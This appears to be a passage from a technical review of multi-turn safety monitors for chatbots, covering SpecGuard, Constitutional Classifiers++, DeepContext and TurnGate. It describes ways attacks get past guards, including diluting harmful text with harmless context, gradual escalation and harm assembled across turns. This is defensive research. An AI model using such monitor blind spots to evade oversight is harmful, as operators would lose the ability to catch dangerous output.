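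Checking messages separately also helps because a guard can miss harmful text when it is surrounded by harmless text. Chen and colleagues placed short texts, some harmful and some not, inside neutral Wikipedia passages, then increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless material rather than the length. In the six guards they examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. When real chat conversations replaced the Wikipedia passages, average recall across those six guards fell similarly, from 69% to 27%.

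On inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six guards caught 48% of harmful texts when given the full input and 70% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful text. An operator doesn't know in advance which part to keep, but can apply the any-turn rule to pieces of text by cutting a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checking each one, and raising an alarm if any looks unsafe. When the surrounding material was chat, a version that adapted piece size to input length raised average F1 from 0.47 to 0.71.

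This experiment favours separate checks because the researchers put all the harm into one passage. It gives good reason to expect that a guard reading a long conversation will sometimes miss a harmful reply it would have caught if it had read that reply alone. It doesn't show how well guards detect harm spread over many turns. The effect also varies a lot between guards. Recall for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an open guard from OpenAI, fell by only 15 percentage points over the full range of lengths, so better guards may largely avoid the problem.

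### The same detector with and without the history

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared the two approaches more directly. Their detector converts each text into a point in a high-dimensional space and is trained to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. It scores a new text from its distances to the nearest cluster of harmful examples and the nearest cluster of harmless ones. They ran it on each user message alone and, separately, on all the user messages up to that point, applying the any-turn rule in both cases.

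They tested it on 896 conversations held back from training. Of these, 568 were harmful, 168 were entirely harmless, and 160 used toxic or alarming words for a harmless purpose. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Current message only | All user messages so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations missed (of 568) | 36 (6.34%) | 24 (4.23%) |
| Harmless conversations flagged (of 328) | 168 (51.22%) | 72 (21.95%) |
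| – entirely harmless (of 168) | 48 (28.57%) | 0 (0%) |
| – alarming words, harmless purpose (of 160) | 120 (75.00%) | 72 (45.00%) |
| Accuracy | 77.23% | 89.29% |

The detector caught 12 more harmful conversations and raised 96 fewer false alarms when it was given the history, so most of the benefit came from recognising harmless conversations. It already caught 94% of the harmful ones from single messages, which fits the assumption that an attack usually contains a suspicious message. But it also flagged half of the harmless conversations, and a detector that flags so much will catch most attacks regardless of what it has learned. Flagging every conversation would have given an accuracy of 63%.

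Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of threshold. Qiu and Li set it using complete requests, each written as a single prompt, and kept it fixed for both tests. By the end of a conversation, the accumulated messages look much like a complete request, while a single message is only a fragment of one, so the detector was closer to the conditions it was tuned for when it had the history. A threshold set on complete prompts can transfer poorly to conversations. A second detector in the study, an ordinary classifier using the same text representation, wrongly flagged 11% of harmless complete prompts, but under the any-turn rule it flagged every conversation, with or without the history. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of input would have made the comparison fairer.

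Chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point difference across 896 conversations, although the conversations come in groups that share a goal and so are not all independent. The reported figures come from the last of six versions of the detector saved during training, which was also the most accurate with the history. The first version flagged everything in both tests, but in the other five the history improved accuracy by 9 to 13 points.

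The bigger limitation is that the experiment replayed fixed user messages with no chatbot answering them, so the detector had no replies to read. The experiment therefore supports using the history when a detector judges users' messages, but it doesn't test the strongest argument for separate checks, that the harm becomes visible in the reply.

### Judging a reply together with the message it answers

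A reply can be hard to judge without the message it answers. "Yes, you can double that" is good advice if the user asked about the basil in a sauce, but it could be fatal if they asked about a painkiller. An exchange classifier therefore assesses the message and reply together.

Anthropic's first classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons checked messages and replies separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that some attacks exploited this separation, because a reply that looks harmless alone can be easy to recognise as harmful next to the message that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which first assesses the user's message, then checks the reply in the context of that message, in small batches of tokens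 as the model writes.

People trying to break the defences found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half. But two is a small number, and if both systems were equally robust and every query were equally likely to succeed, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. This comparison is less convincing than the reason for the change.

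The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the system it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs much less in front of it. In the final system, a small calculation called a probe uses the internal activity that Claude already produces while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This cut the extra computing to about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier had needed. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious vulnerability. Experts outside the bounty programme had found ways to defeat an intermediate version across many questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

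The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, and some of those were presumably harmful. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per turn would affect about 1% of harmless 20-turn conversations and 5% of 100-turn conversations. The any-turn rule is workable at that rate. But these classifiers cover only a narrow range of weapons-related content, and a guard that also covers topics like self-harm, fraud and harassment will have more opportunities for error.

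Cunningham and colleagues say that their classifier judges each part of a reply in its full conversational context, so it may use earlier turns as well as the latest message. Their comparison of whole systems does not show how much each contributes. A simpler exchange classifier that read only the latest message and reply would keep most of the cost and auditing advantages of checking them separately.

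### When every exchange looks harmless

A checker can detect some failures caused by the conversation history without seeing that history. For instance, a checker with the bank's price list could catch the chatbot's wrong answer about the withdrawal fee by reading the reply alone.

Suppose instead that a user mentions on turn two that she takes a blood thinner. On turn nine she asks what to take for a headache, and the chatbot suggests ibuprofen. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding, but the same question and answer appear in many harmless conversations. A detector that reads only this exchange has to treat all those conversations alike. If five of every 1,000 users who have the exchange take blood thinners, the detector can flag all 1,000 and raise 995 false alarms, or flag none and miss all five. A more capable detector would have the same two options, since its input would also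 leave out turn two. The inbox agent's deletions pose the same problem.

Harm can also accumulate. It may be kind for a companion chatbot to tell an unwell user that she will probably feel better tomorrow, but if it says so every evening for a month, she may put off seeing a doctor. Someone could also use many replies to collect pieces of general knowledge that the chatbot would refuse to put together in one. Lowering the guard's threshold does not help in either case, because the guard would then also flag everyone who receives a single kind remark or piece of general knowledge.

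## The case for tracking the whole conversation with scores and rules

A guard model that reads one exchange at a time classifies a kind remark the same way whether it is the first or the thirtieth. A conversation monitor can distinguish the two because it also uses information from earlier turns. Some monitors learn which information to keep by training on labelled conversations, while others use a formula or rules that a person wrote. An operator can read the formula or rules, edit them without retraining a model, and work out why an alarm went off.

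### Averages and running sums

The simplest monitor gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores, perhaps with more weight on recent turns. Let $s_i$ be the risk of turn $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Since no turn is riskier than the riskiest one,

$$\sum_i w_i s_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_j s_j \;=\; \max_j s_j .$$

A conversation's average risk score can never exceed the score of its riskiest turn. Ten turns that each score 0.3 average 0.3, the same as a single such turn. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, a user can continue at 0.3 indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

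The any-turn rule compares the conversation's highest score with the threshold. An average can't exceed that score, so at equal thresholds it can't catch any conversation that the any-turn rule misses, although it may raise fewer false alarms. Lowering the average's threshold to 0.3 would catch the ten-turn conversation, but it would also flag everyone whose only message scores 0.3.

Persistent suspicious behaviour can raise the average of a conversation's turn scores only up to the score of the riskiest turn. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, encountered this limit in a firewall that checks messages on their way to a model. The firewall's average gave the last turn twice the weight of the first. Five of nine hand-written attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern. Corll slightly overstates the problem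 by claiming that such an attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. With equal weights, one turn at 0.3 among nine at zero averages only 0.03.

A running sum has no such ceiling. *SafeDream* (2026) scores each turn's risk with a trained detector, subtracts the usual score for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a total that never falls below zero. If the usual score is 0.1, one turn at 0.3 adds 0.2 and ten such turns add 2.0. (The real system does the sum in log-odds.) However, some harmless conversations also score above the usual level. A nurse whose questions about overdoses score 0.15 each would reach the same total after 40 turns.

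### Peak, persistence and variety

Corll's replacement for the average starts from the riskiest turn and adds to it. The firewall compares each user message, and any text returned by a tool, with lists of phrases in several categories, such as attempts to change the chatbot's role (weight 0.5) or claims that someone in authority has given permission (0.3). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1. The score for the conversation is

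$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\; P + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(k-1) + b\right).$$

$P$ is the peak, the score of the riskiest turn. The second term measures persistence, where $m$ of the $n$ turns matched something. The third measures variety, where $k$ is the number of different categories matched (the term is zero if nothing matched). The last term, $b$, adds 0.2 if the scores have risen steadily over at least the last three turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The firewall blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

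If four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories, the total is 0.875 and the firewall blocks the request. That total is the peak of 0.5, plus $0.45 \times 2/4 = 0.225$ for persistence and 0.15 for variety. The weighted average of the same turns is about 0.23. A single match at 0.3 on the last of four turns gives a total of 0.41, and the firewall allows the request.

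Ten turns at 0.3 in one category now score 0.75, enough for a block. But a conversation of only two turns, both at 0.3, gets the same score, because the formula measures the share of turns that match, not their number. The share also falls whenever the user says something harmless, so a conversation with seven matching turns out of eight scores 0.694 and passes. The formula therefore replaces one ceiling with another, since the score can be at most 0.45 above the peak when all the matches fall in one category and neither bonus applies.

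Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Precision was 81.5%, but attacks made up 5.5% of the test, a far larger share than most live services would see. The 54 misses are consistent with the arithmetic above. In 39 of them, the only matches were in a low-weight category and too few turns matched. In the other 15, harmless opening turns had lowered the share of turns that matched.

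The recall figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but nine of the attacks are synthetic. Corll took suspicious sentences from a collection of single adversarial prompts, sorted them into four of the categories that the firewall checks for, and assembled them into conversations. The firewall should therefore do well on them. The false-positive rate is more informative, because 10,000 of the harmless conversations were real exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and all 121 false alarms came from these. Typical causes were role-play and fiction with authority figures. However, every turn in these real conversations already had a non-toxic label, so the hardest harmless cases may be missing.

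The detector may also have been tested on data used to tune it. Corll says the results come from a fifth of the data, which was held out from tuning, but the 10,654 conversations in the results are exactly the sum of all the datasets listed, and the chart of the tuning runs shows the same counts. Tuning had a large effect. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because at 0.400 all the attacks made up entirely of 0.3-weight turns reached 0.7 together.

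On two further sets, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering, the formula caught nothing. Corll left both out of the main results as outside the scope of phrase matching, which is fair for a firewall that has to decide in microseconds. But gradual escalation is the attack most people have in mind when they ask for a conversation monitor. If every message is polite, every turn scores zero, so no formula for combining the scores can detect the attack.

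One way to avoid this problem is to score the course of the conversation instead of suspicious phrases. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) combines three signals: how far the subject has moved from the user's original purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed about any one person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. Their weights are fixed at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 respectively. The harmful and harmless test sessions all had exactly eight turns, so the detector could not tell them apart by counting turns. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.60, and on a version of the test with five kinds of attack it was 0.523, barely better than guessing.

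Searching for better weights raised the second figure to 0.784, with 95% of the weight on the refusal signal. This signal comes from a list of refusal phrases, and it agreed with a guard model's labels on only 11.5% of the 200 turns checked. Mishra and colleagues use a trained model for detection and keep the fixed mix only for explaining results. Harmless conversations also change subject, and a chatbot may refuse less often because the user has clarified a legitimate question, but a total score can't show which of these happened.

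### Facts and rules instead of a total

*SpecGuard* describes a monitor that keeps track of particular events and the order in which they happen. After each turn, it records which of 15 facts are true:

| About | Facts |
|---|---|
| The history | The conversation concerns a harmful aim; an earlier turn established the aim that the user now refers to |
| The user's message | It states a harmful aim; asks for steps or other means of carrying something out; uses an evasion tactic; asks the chatbot to continue; makes the request more specific or committed; refers back to an earlier aim |
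| The reply | It has real substance; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; makes an action possible; contains harmful content directed at a particular target or claim; helps partially; refuses effectively |

The monitor finds these facts with matchers rather than a trained model. Fifty-two fixed text matchers for English and Chinese look for things like numbered steps, quantities, refusals and words from a harmful subject area. Six further matchers connect pieces of evidence. For example, a request to continue counts as continuing a harmful aim only if an earlier turn contained an aim of the same kind that is still active.

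Ten rules then specify which combinations of facts are forbidden. Four concern a single turn. One of these applies when the user states a harmful aim and asks how to carry it out, and the reply gives procedural detail without refusing. The other six concern two turns in a row. One applies when the chatbot refuses, the user renews the request and the chatbot then gives detailed help. Another applies when partial help leads to a more specific request and then to detailed help. No rule applies unless the chatbot has provided something of substance, so SpecGuard never raises an alarm over a user's request alone.

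The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, which engineers also use to check robots and self-driving cars. The two-turn rules all have the form

$$\mathbf{F}(H \wedge \mathbf{X}\,G).$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next turn". The formula is true when $H$ is true in some turn and $G$ is true in the next turn. In the rule about continued requests, $H$ is "the user states a harmful aim" and $G$ is "the user asks the chatbot to continue, and the reply gives detailed help without refusing".

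Software translates each rule into a small automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states and changes state according to its input. A rule about a single turn needs two states, and a rule about two turns needs three, which can be called waiting, pending and alarm. The three-state automaton starts in waiting and moves to pending when $H$ is true. If $G$ is true in the next turn, it moves to alarm and stays there. If $G$ is false but $H$ is true again, it stays in pending, and the newer turn becomes the first of the two. If both are false, it returns to waiting.

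Here are two three-turn conversations that differ only in the second turn:

| Turn | Conversation A | State afterwards | Conversation B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Waiting | | Waiting |
| 1 | $H$ | Pending | $H$ | Pending |
| 2 | $H$ | Pending | Neither | Waiting |
| 3 | $G$ | Alarm | $G$ | Waiting |

In conversation B, a single unrelated turn breaks the connection, so this rule never raises an alarm. SpecGuard bridges such gaps with its facts about the history. Another rule starts from the fact "an earlier turn established the aim". This can still be true on turn two of conversation B, but only if the matchers treat the aim from turn one as active. The automaton can then raise an alarm on turn three.

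### Holding the reply and keeping the evidence

In live use, SpecGuard holds the chatbot's new reply in a buffer, hidden from the user. It works out the facts for the turn and tries them on copies of the ten automata. If no copy reaches the alarm state, the monitor saves the new states and releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the reply, keeps the old states, and passes the case to the operator's chosen procedure. Because the user has to wait for the complete reply, the chatbot can't display its answer word by word as most products do. The checking itself is fast, averaging 13.8 milliseconds per turn over 17,913 turns on an ordinary Apple processor.

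Each alarm comes with a record of the rule, the turns and facts that satisfied it, the passages behind those facts, and fingerprints of the rule and the sequence of facts. An auditor can run the record through the automaton again and should get the same alarm. The record is much more useful than a risk score such as 0.83. If the alarm was a mistake, the auditor can see which sentence was handled incorrectly and by which matcher, and then correct the matcher.

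In a test of 5,000 random sequences of facts, 995 sequences raised alarms, and all 1,652 of the resulting records produced the same result when replayed. The sequences contained no text, so the test shows that the logic is consistent but not whether the facts were right.

### Results beside four guard models

The evaluation used 10,075 dialogues from three test sets. Two are the Chinese and English versions of *SafeDialBench* (2025), whose dialogues run from three to ten turns and contain seven kinds of jailbreak attempt. In these two sets, a dialogue counts as harmful if the chatbot gave an unsafe reply. The third, SafeMTData, contains automatically generated attacks and harmless dialogues. Four open guard models judged each exchange in the same dialogues separately, and the any-turn rule turned their labels into a verdict on each dialogue. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive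 rate.

| Detector | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard-7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |

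SpecGuard caught far more harmful dialogues than any of the guards. In English it also raised many more false alarms, on roughly 175 of 1,634 harmless dialogues. Most of those harmless dialogues are probably attacks that the chatbot handled safely. These are harder to tell from harmful dialogues than a request for a recipe is, so the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations could be quite different.

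The researchers ran the guards with their original settings and did not adjust the thresholds for these dialogues. In English, ShieldGemma caught only 9.5% of the harmful dialogues, but its ROC-AUC was 0.901, against 0.943 for SpecGuard, which means its scores ranked harmful dialogues above harmless ones nearly as reliably as SpecGuard's did. With a lower threshold, ShieldGemma would have caught many more harmful dialogues but also raised more false alarms.

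Some of the ROC-AUC figures are inconsistent with the guards' verdicts. GuardReasoner's ROC-AUC on SafeMTData is 0.342, which is worse than guessing, yet it flagged 58.3% of the harmful dialogues and left 93.5% of the harmless ones unflagged. If those verdicts came from a threshold on the same score, the harmful dialogue would have scored higher in at least $0.583 \times 0.935 \approx 54.5\%$ of pairs of one harmful and one harmless dialogue, so the ROC-AUC would be at least 0.545. GuardReasoner's ROC-AUC must therefore have been computed from different scores than its verdicts. WildGuard's figure has the same inconsistency.

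SafeMTData also labels an attack as positive even if the chatbot refused at the end. A guard that looks for harmful replies may be right to flag nothing in such a dialogue, but the table counts this as a miss. The same should apply to SpecGuard, because all its rules require the chatbot to have helped. Its recall of 90.7% means either that the chatbot gave some detail during most of these attacks or that the matchers sometimes mistook harmless text for help. The published results don't separate the two.

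The comparison's main gap is the lack of a good guard model that reads the whole conversation. The four guards judged each exchange in isolation, so their results reflect both the quality of the models and the missing conversation history. Mishra and colleagues found that two other guard models, given complete transcripts, separated harmful from harmless sessions almost perfectly on a synthetic test where the team's own fixed mix was close to guessing.

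### How much comes from history

The researchers also ran the four single-turn rules and the six two-turn rules separately, using the same extracted facts. This should show how much SpecGuard gains from connecting one turn with the next.

| F1 | Single-turn rules only | Two-turn rules only | All ten | Extra harmful dialogues caught by adding the two-turn rules | Extra false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
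| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 25 of 1,981 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 172 of 2,005 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.939 | 184 of 1,680 | 5 |

By themselves, the single-turn rules catch about 97%, 88% and 80% of the harmful dialogues in the three sets, far more than any of the four guards. The two-turn rules add very little in the Chinese set, but in the other two they catch another 9% and 11% of the harmful dialogues with very few extra false alarms. That gain is worthwhile for an operator, though much smaller than the gap between SpecGuard and the guards.

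The two kinds of rule also overlap heavily. In English, the two-turn rules alone do better than the single-turn rules alone, and adding the single-turn rules improves F1 by only 0.012. Most harmful dialogues evidently contain both kinds of pattern, so how much credit each kind gets depends on which one you count first.

Removing the two-turn rules does not remove the history. A rule counts as "single-turn" if its facts are all true in the same turn, even if they depend on earlier text. One of the four single-turn rules applies when "the conversation concerns a harmful aim" and the reply names a specific method, and the first of those conditions depends on the history. The facts about the user's message can also draw on earlier turns, because the monitor extracts them from the whole dialogue up to that point. The 0.006 to 0.062 improvement in F1 is therefore the benefit of the two-turn rules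 and probably understates the benefit of history. To measure the benefit of history, the researchers would have to extract the facts again from each exchange in isolation.

All ten rules require a reply that gives real help toward a harmful aim, so a good enough exchange classifier could detect that reply in most cases. The rules would not catch the case of the woman on a blood thinner whose chatbot recommends ibuprofen, because neither she nor the chatbot has a harmful aim. An operator could write a rule for that case if the matchers recognised medicines and $\mathbf{F}(H \wedge \mathbf{X}G)$ were changed to allow any number of turns between $H$ and $G$. But someone would have to think of the dangerous pattern beforehand. The dialogues in the evaluation also averaged just under five turns, so the evaluation does not cover failures that develop over hundreds of turns.

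### What the proofs leave out

*SpecGuard* proves that each automaton raises an alarm exactly when its rule is satisfied, that live monitoring and later auditing give the same verdict, and that later turns cannot cancel an alarm. These proofs cover only what happens after the matchers have produced the facts. If a user states a harmful aim in words that no matcher recognises, the fact is missing, so the automaton correctly stays in its waiting state and the harmful reply goes out. If the matchers overlook an unusually worded refusal, the automaton may raise a false alarm even though it is applying its rule correctly. The paper acknowledges this limit, but readers who see "formal guarantees" in a security product may not notice it.

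The matchers also make more of the decision than the design suggests. SpecGuard excludes any fact that amounts to a verdict, such as "the reply is unsafe", so that only the rules can decide. But for two of the facts it allows, a text matcher judges whether the content is harmful, which is the hardest part of the decision, before the rules apply. SpecGuard defines procedural detail to include concrete harmful detail, and part of the evidence for it comes from an internal label called "harmful action details delivered". It defines targeted content as harmful content, and part of the evidence for that comes from a label called "argumentative harm delivered".

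So it matters how well the matchers handle unfamiliar wording. The researchers wrote them using safety policies, studies of known attacks and separate development conversations, then froze them before the evaluation, which is good practice. But the evaluation replayed recorded dialogues, so no attacker was trying to avoid the matchers, even though the threat model assumes an attacker who adapts. The paper also notes that publishing the rules could help people evade them. Languages other than English and Chinese would need new patterns.

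### Letting a language model make the judgements

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, replace fixed matchers with a language model that answers three questions. How risky is the current message, from 1 to 5? Does the conversation so far suggest a harmful plan? Might the last reply help someone cause harm later? A short formula combines the answers:

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right) h.$$

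$R$ is the rating of the current message, and $h$ is larger when the answers about the history and the previous reply are worrying. The system also adds a penalty if $F$ has not fallen over three turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

The factor in brackets depends on the current message, whereas the similar-looking fading memory in many running scores depends on time. The history counts in full if the message is rated 1, half if it is rated 3, and not at all if it is rated 5, since that message is alarming enough by itself. Suspicion from earlier messages therefore matters most when the latest one looks innocent, which suits the detection of gradual escalation.

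Ma and colleagues tested the system against two automated multi-turn attack methods on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, 73% to 100% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% to 4.0% with the system. In one of these tests, removing the check of the conversation history raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26%, and removing the reply check as well raised it to 33%. Removing a component also lowers the scores, so lower thresholds might have recovered some of the loss. Even so, history contributes much more here than the two-turn rules do in SpecGuard.

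The formula matters much less. Attack success stayed below 2% with all six variations, including one without the bracketed factor. Shuffling the earlier turns before the history check raised attack success only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The language model seems to rely mostly on the content of the earlier turns and little on their order. Ma and colleagues also report that more than 70% of attacks in one test first triggered a refusal on the second turn or later, and take this as evidence for tracking risk over time. This is weak evidence, because a detector without memory would also trigger its first refusal on turn two if that turn's message were the first suspicious one.

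Better judgement takes longer, with checks taking about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama on a single consumer graphics card. Most of that time went on rereading the history. Faster hardware would help, but SpecGuard takes only 13.8 milliseconds, which is about a thousand times faster. The system also examines a reply only after the user has received it, so it can't stop a harmful reply and can only take it into account on the next turn.

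Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model, to 12.4% for Qwen and 18.8% for Llama. But the harmless requests in that test were single messages with no conversation before them, so the history check could not raise a false alarm. False alarms in long, harmless conversations matter most for a monitor that refuses every later message once it has refused one.

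## Detectors trained on whole conversations

Unlike Corll and SpecGuard's designers, a developer who trains a detector on thousands of labelled conversations doesn't have to write down every dangerous pattern. But the detector then depends on the attacks in its training data.

### A memory of fixed size

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector from the AI security company Highflame that never rereads the conversation. A small language model turns each user message into a vector $e_t$, a list of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network keeps a second list, the hidden state $h_t$, and updates it after every message:

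$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t .$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous turn, $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The network computes $\tilde{h}_t$ and $z_t$ from the new message and the old state. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of the old value to replace. After ten turns, about 35% of the original value remains if the entry stays at 0.1, and about 0.1% remains if it stays at 0.5. Training can therefore produce a state that keeps some information for many turns and quickly drops the rest.

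A classifier then reads the new state together with $e_t$ and outputs the probability of harm. It receives $e_t$ directly, so one blatant message can set off an alarm without any history. The state has 2,048 numbers per layer however long the conversation is, so the work per turn doesn't grow. Processing a turn took an average of 19 milliseconds on a GPU and 474 on a CPU. However, the encoder takes only the user's messages, so the detector can't directly distinguish a request that the chatbot refused from one that it answered.

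On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for each of the two best competitors, the guard models Llama-Prompt-Guard-2 and Granite-Guardian-3.3.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this lead comes from DeepContext's memory. Granite also received the last five turns. (With the full conversation it scored slightly lower, 0.65.) On a test of single messages, where memory is useless, DeepContext still scored 0.98, against 0.78 for Granite and 0.59 for Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, so some of its advantage must come from the encoder or the training data. The paper doesn't report results for a version of DeepContext without the recurrent state, which would have shown how much.

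The test favoured DeepContext in two other ways. A third of the attacks and a quarter of the harmless conversations came from collections that the developers had used for training, although they kept the test examples out of the training data. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns against four for the harmless conversations, and a detector can use length alone to identify some attacks.

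### Comparing summaries of the messages

A fixed-size state can lose a detail before that detail becomes important. The detector built by Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler instead keeps a separate record of each message. It first runs an encoder on each user message and reply separately, up to 256 tokens each. The encoder produces one summary vector for the message and one vector for each of its tokens. A second network then compares the summaries of up to 24 messages, looks up individual tokens where they help, and gives the conversation a single score.

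The saving comes from the way attention works. A model that reads the full text at once compares every token with every other token, while the encoder only compares tokens within the same message. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, the number of pairs in each layer is

$$24 \times 256^2 \approx 1.6 \text{ million} \quad \text{instead of} \quad (24 \times 256)^2 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}.$$

The second network adds only about 154,000 pairs per layer. Both designs also process each token individually, so total computation falls by far less than the factor of 24 for attention. For an encoder of this size, a rough count suggests that it falls by a little more than half. An operator could save more by storing the vectors of earlier messages, so that only the newest message needs encoding.

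Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It had a precision of 95.90% and a recall of 92.10%, and it raised false alarms on 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The paper gives Opus an F1 of 0.869, but its reported recall and precision imply 0.840, so the new detector's lead in F1 is larger than the researchers claim.

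The new detector had an advantage, though, because it had trained on 98,626 conversations, many from the same public collections as the test. The researchers removed conversations that matched on any of five criteria. This guards against memorisation, but their term "out-of-distribution" overstates how much the test differed from the training data.

Their ablation is more informative than the comparison with Opus. They kept the message encoder but replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries. Recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, so the detector missed nearly a thousand more jailbreaks, and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Since both kinds of error increased, changing the threshold could not close the gap. Another version, which compared the summaries but couldn't look up individual tokens, had a recall of 90.8% and raised false alarms on 5.1% of harmless conversations.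 So comparing messages with each other finds most of the extra attacks, and the token detail mainly prevents false alarms.

This is good evidence that how a detector combines messages matters. It does not measure the value of history itself, because the average also uses every message. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns. If a user mentions a blood thinner on turn two, the detector no longer has that message on turn twenty.

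In the test, the detector also gave one verdict on each complete conversation. The network has an output for scoring individual messages, but the researchers did not train it. Their results therefore don't show how early the detector would raise an alarm in a live conversation, or how many false alarms it would produce if an operator ran it after every turn. Its F1 of 0.94 also doesn't show that it is better than DeepContext, which scored 0.84, because the two tests used different conversations.

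### Stopping the reply that completes the harm

Suppose someone collects dangerous instructions in pieces, and the eighth reply supplies the last piece. An alarm on turn nine is too late, but an alarm on turn two would also cut off a chemistry student who opened with the same question.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the right moment to intervene as the first turn $t^*$ on which the chatbot's pending reply would give the user enough information to achieve a harmful goal. Its detector, TurnGate, holds back each reply, reads it with the whole conversation, and then passes or blocks it. Reading the reply matters because two users can send the same eight messages and receive very different amounts of detail.

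TurnGate is a language model with four billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on dialogues with $t^*$ marked, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for letting earlier replies through and for blocking at exactly $t^*$, and penalised it for blocking too early, missing $t^*$ or blocking a harmless dialogue. The data combined automated attacks on chemistry and cybersecurity topics with harmless dialogues that used the same technical vocabulary. An automated evaluator decided when the information had become sufficient, so the labels include its mistakes.

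Each detector below judged the same test dialogues:

| Detector | Harmful: blocked on $t^*$ | Harmful: blocked earlier | Harmful: missed | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same base model, trained on one label per dialogue | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, given history and reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
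| GPT-5.2, given user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful dialogues in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of harmful dialogues it missed by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became blocks that came too early. A detector trained on one label per dialogue missed the fewest attacks but blocked 39% of the harmless dialogues, which supports marking the specific turn instead.

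TurnGate cut off one in six harmless dialogues, since a block ends the conversation in this setup. The researchers had chosen these dialogues to resemble attacks, so ordinary users should be cut off less often. Still, a tutoring service for chemistry students might have many similar conversations. The roughly 1,200 harmful test dialogues also come from only about 60 goals, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

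Shen and colleagues argue convincingly that a detector needs to see the reply, but the table doesn't test this. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks with the replies than without them, although it also blocked half as many harmless dialogues. The main results don't compare TurnGate trained with and without replies, which would settle the question.

TurnGate also did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity. Training only on cybersecurity raised its miss rate on chemistry attacks from 12% to 41%. The researchers call this degradation moderate, which seems optimistic because the miss rate more than doubled in both cases.

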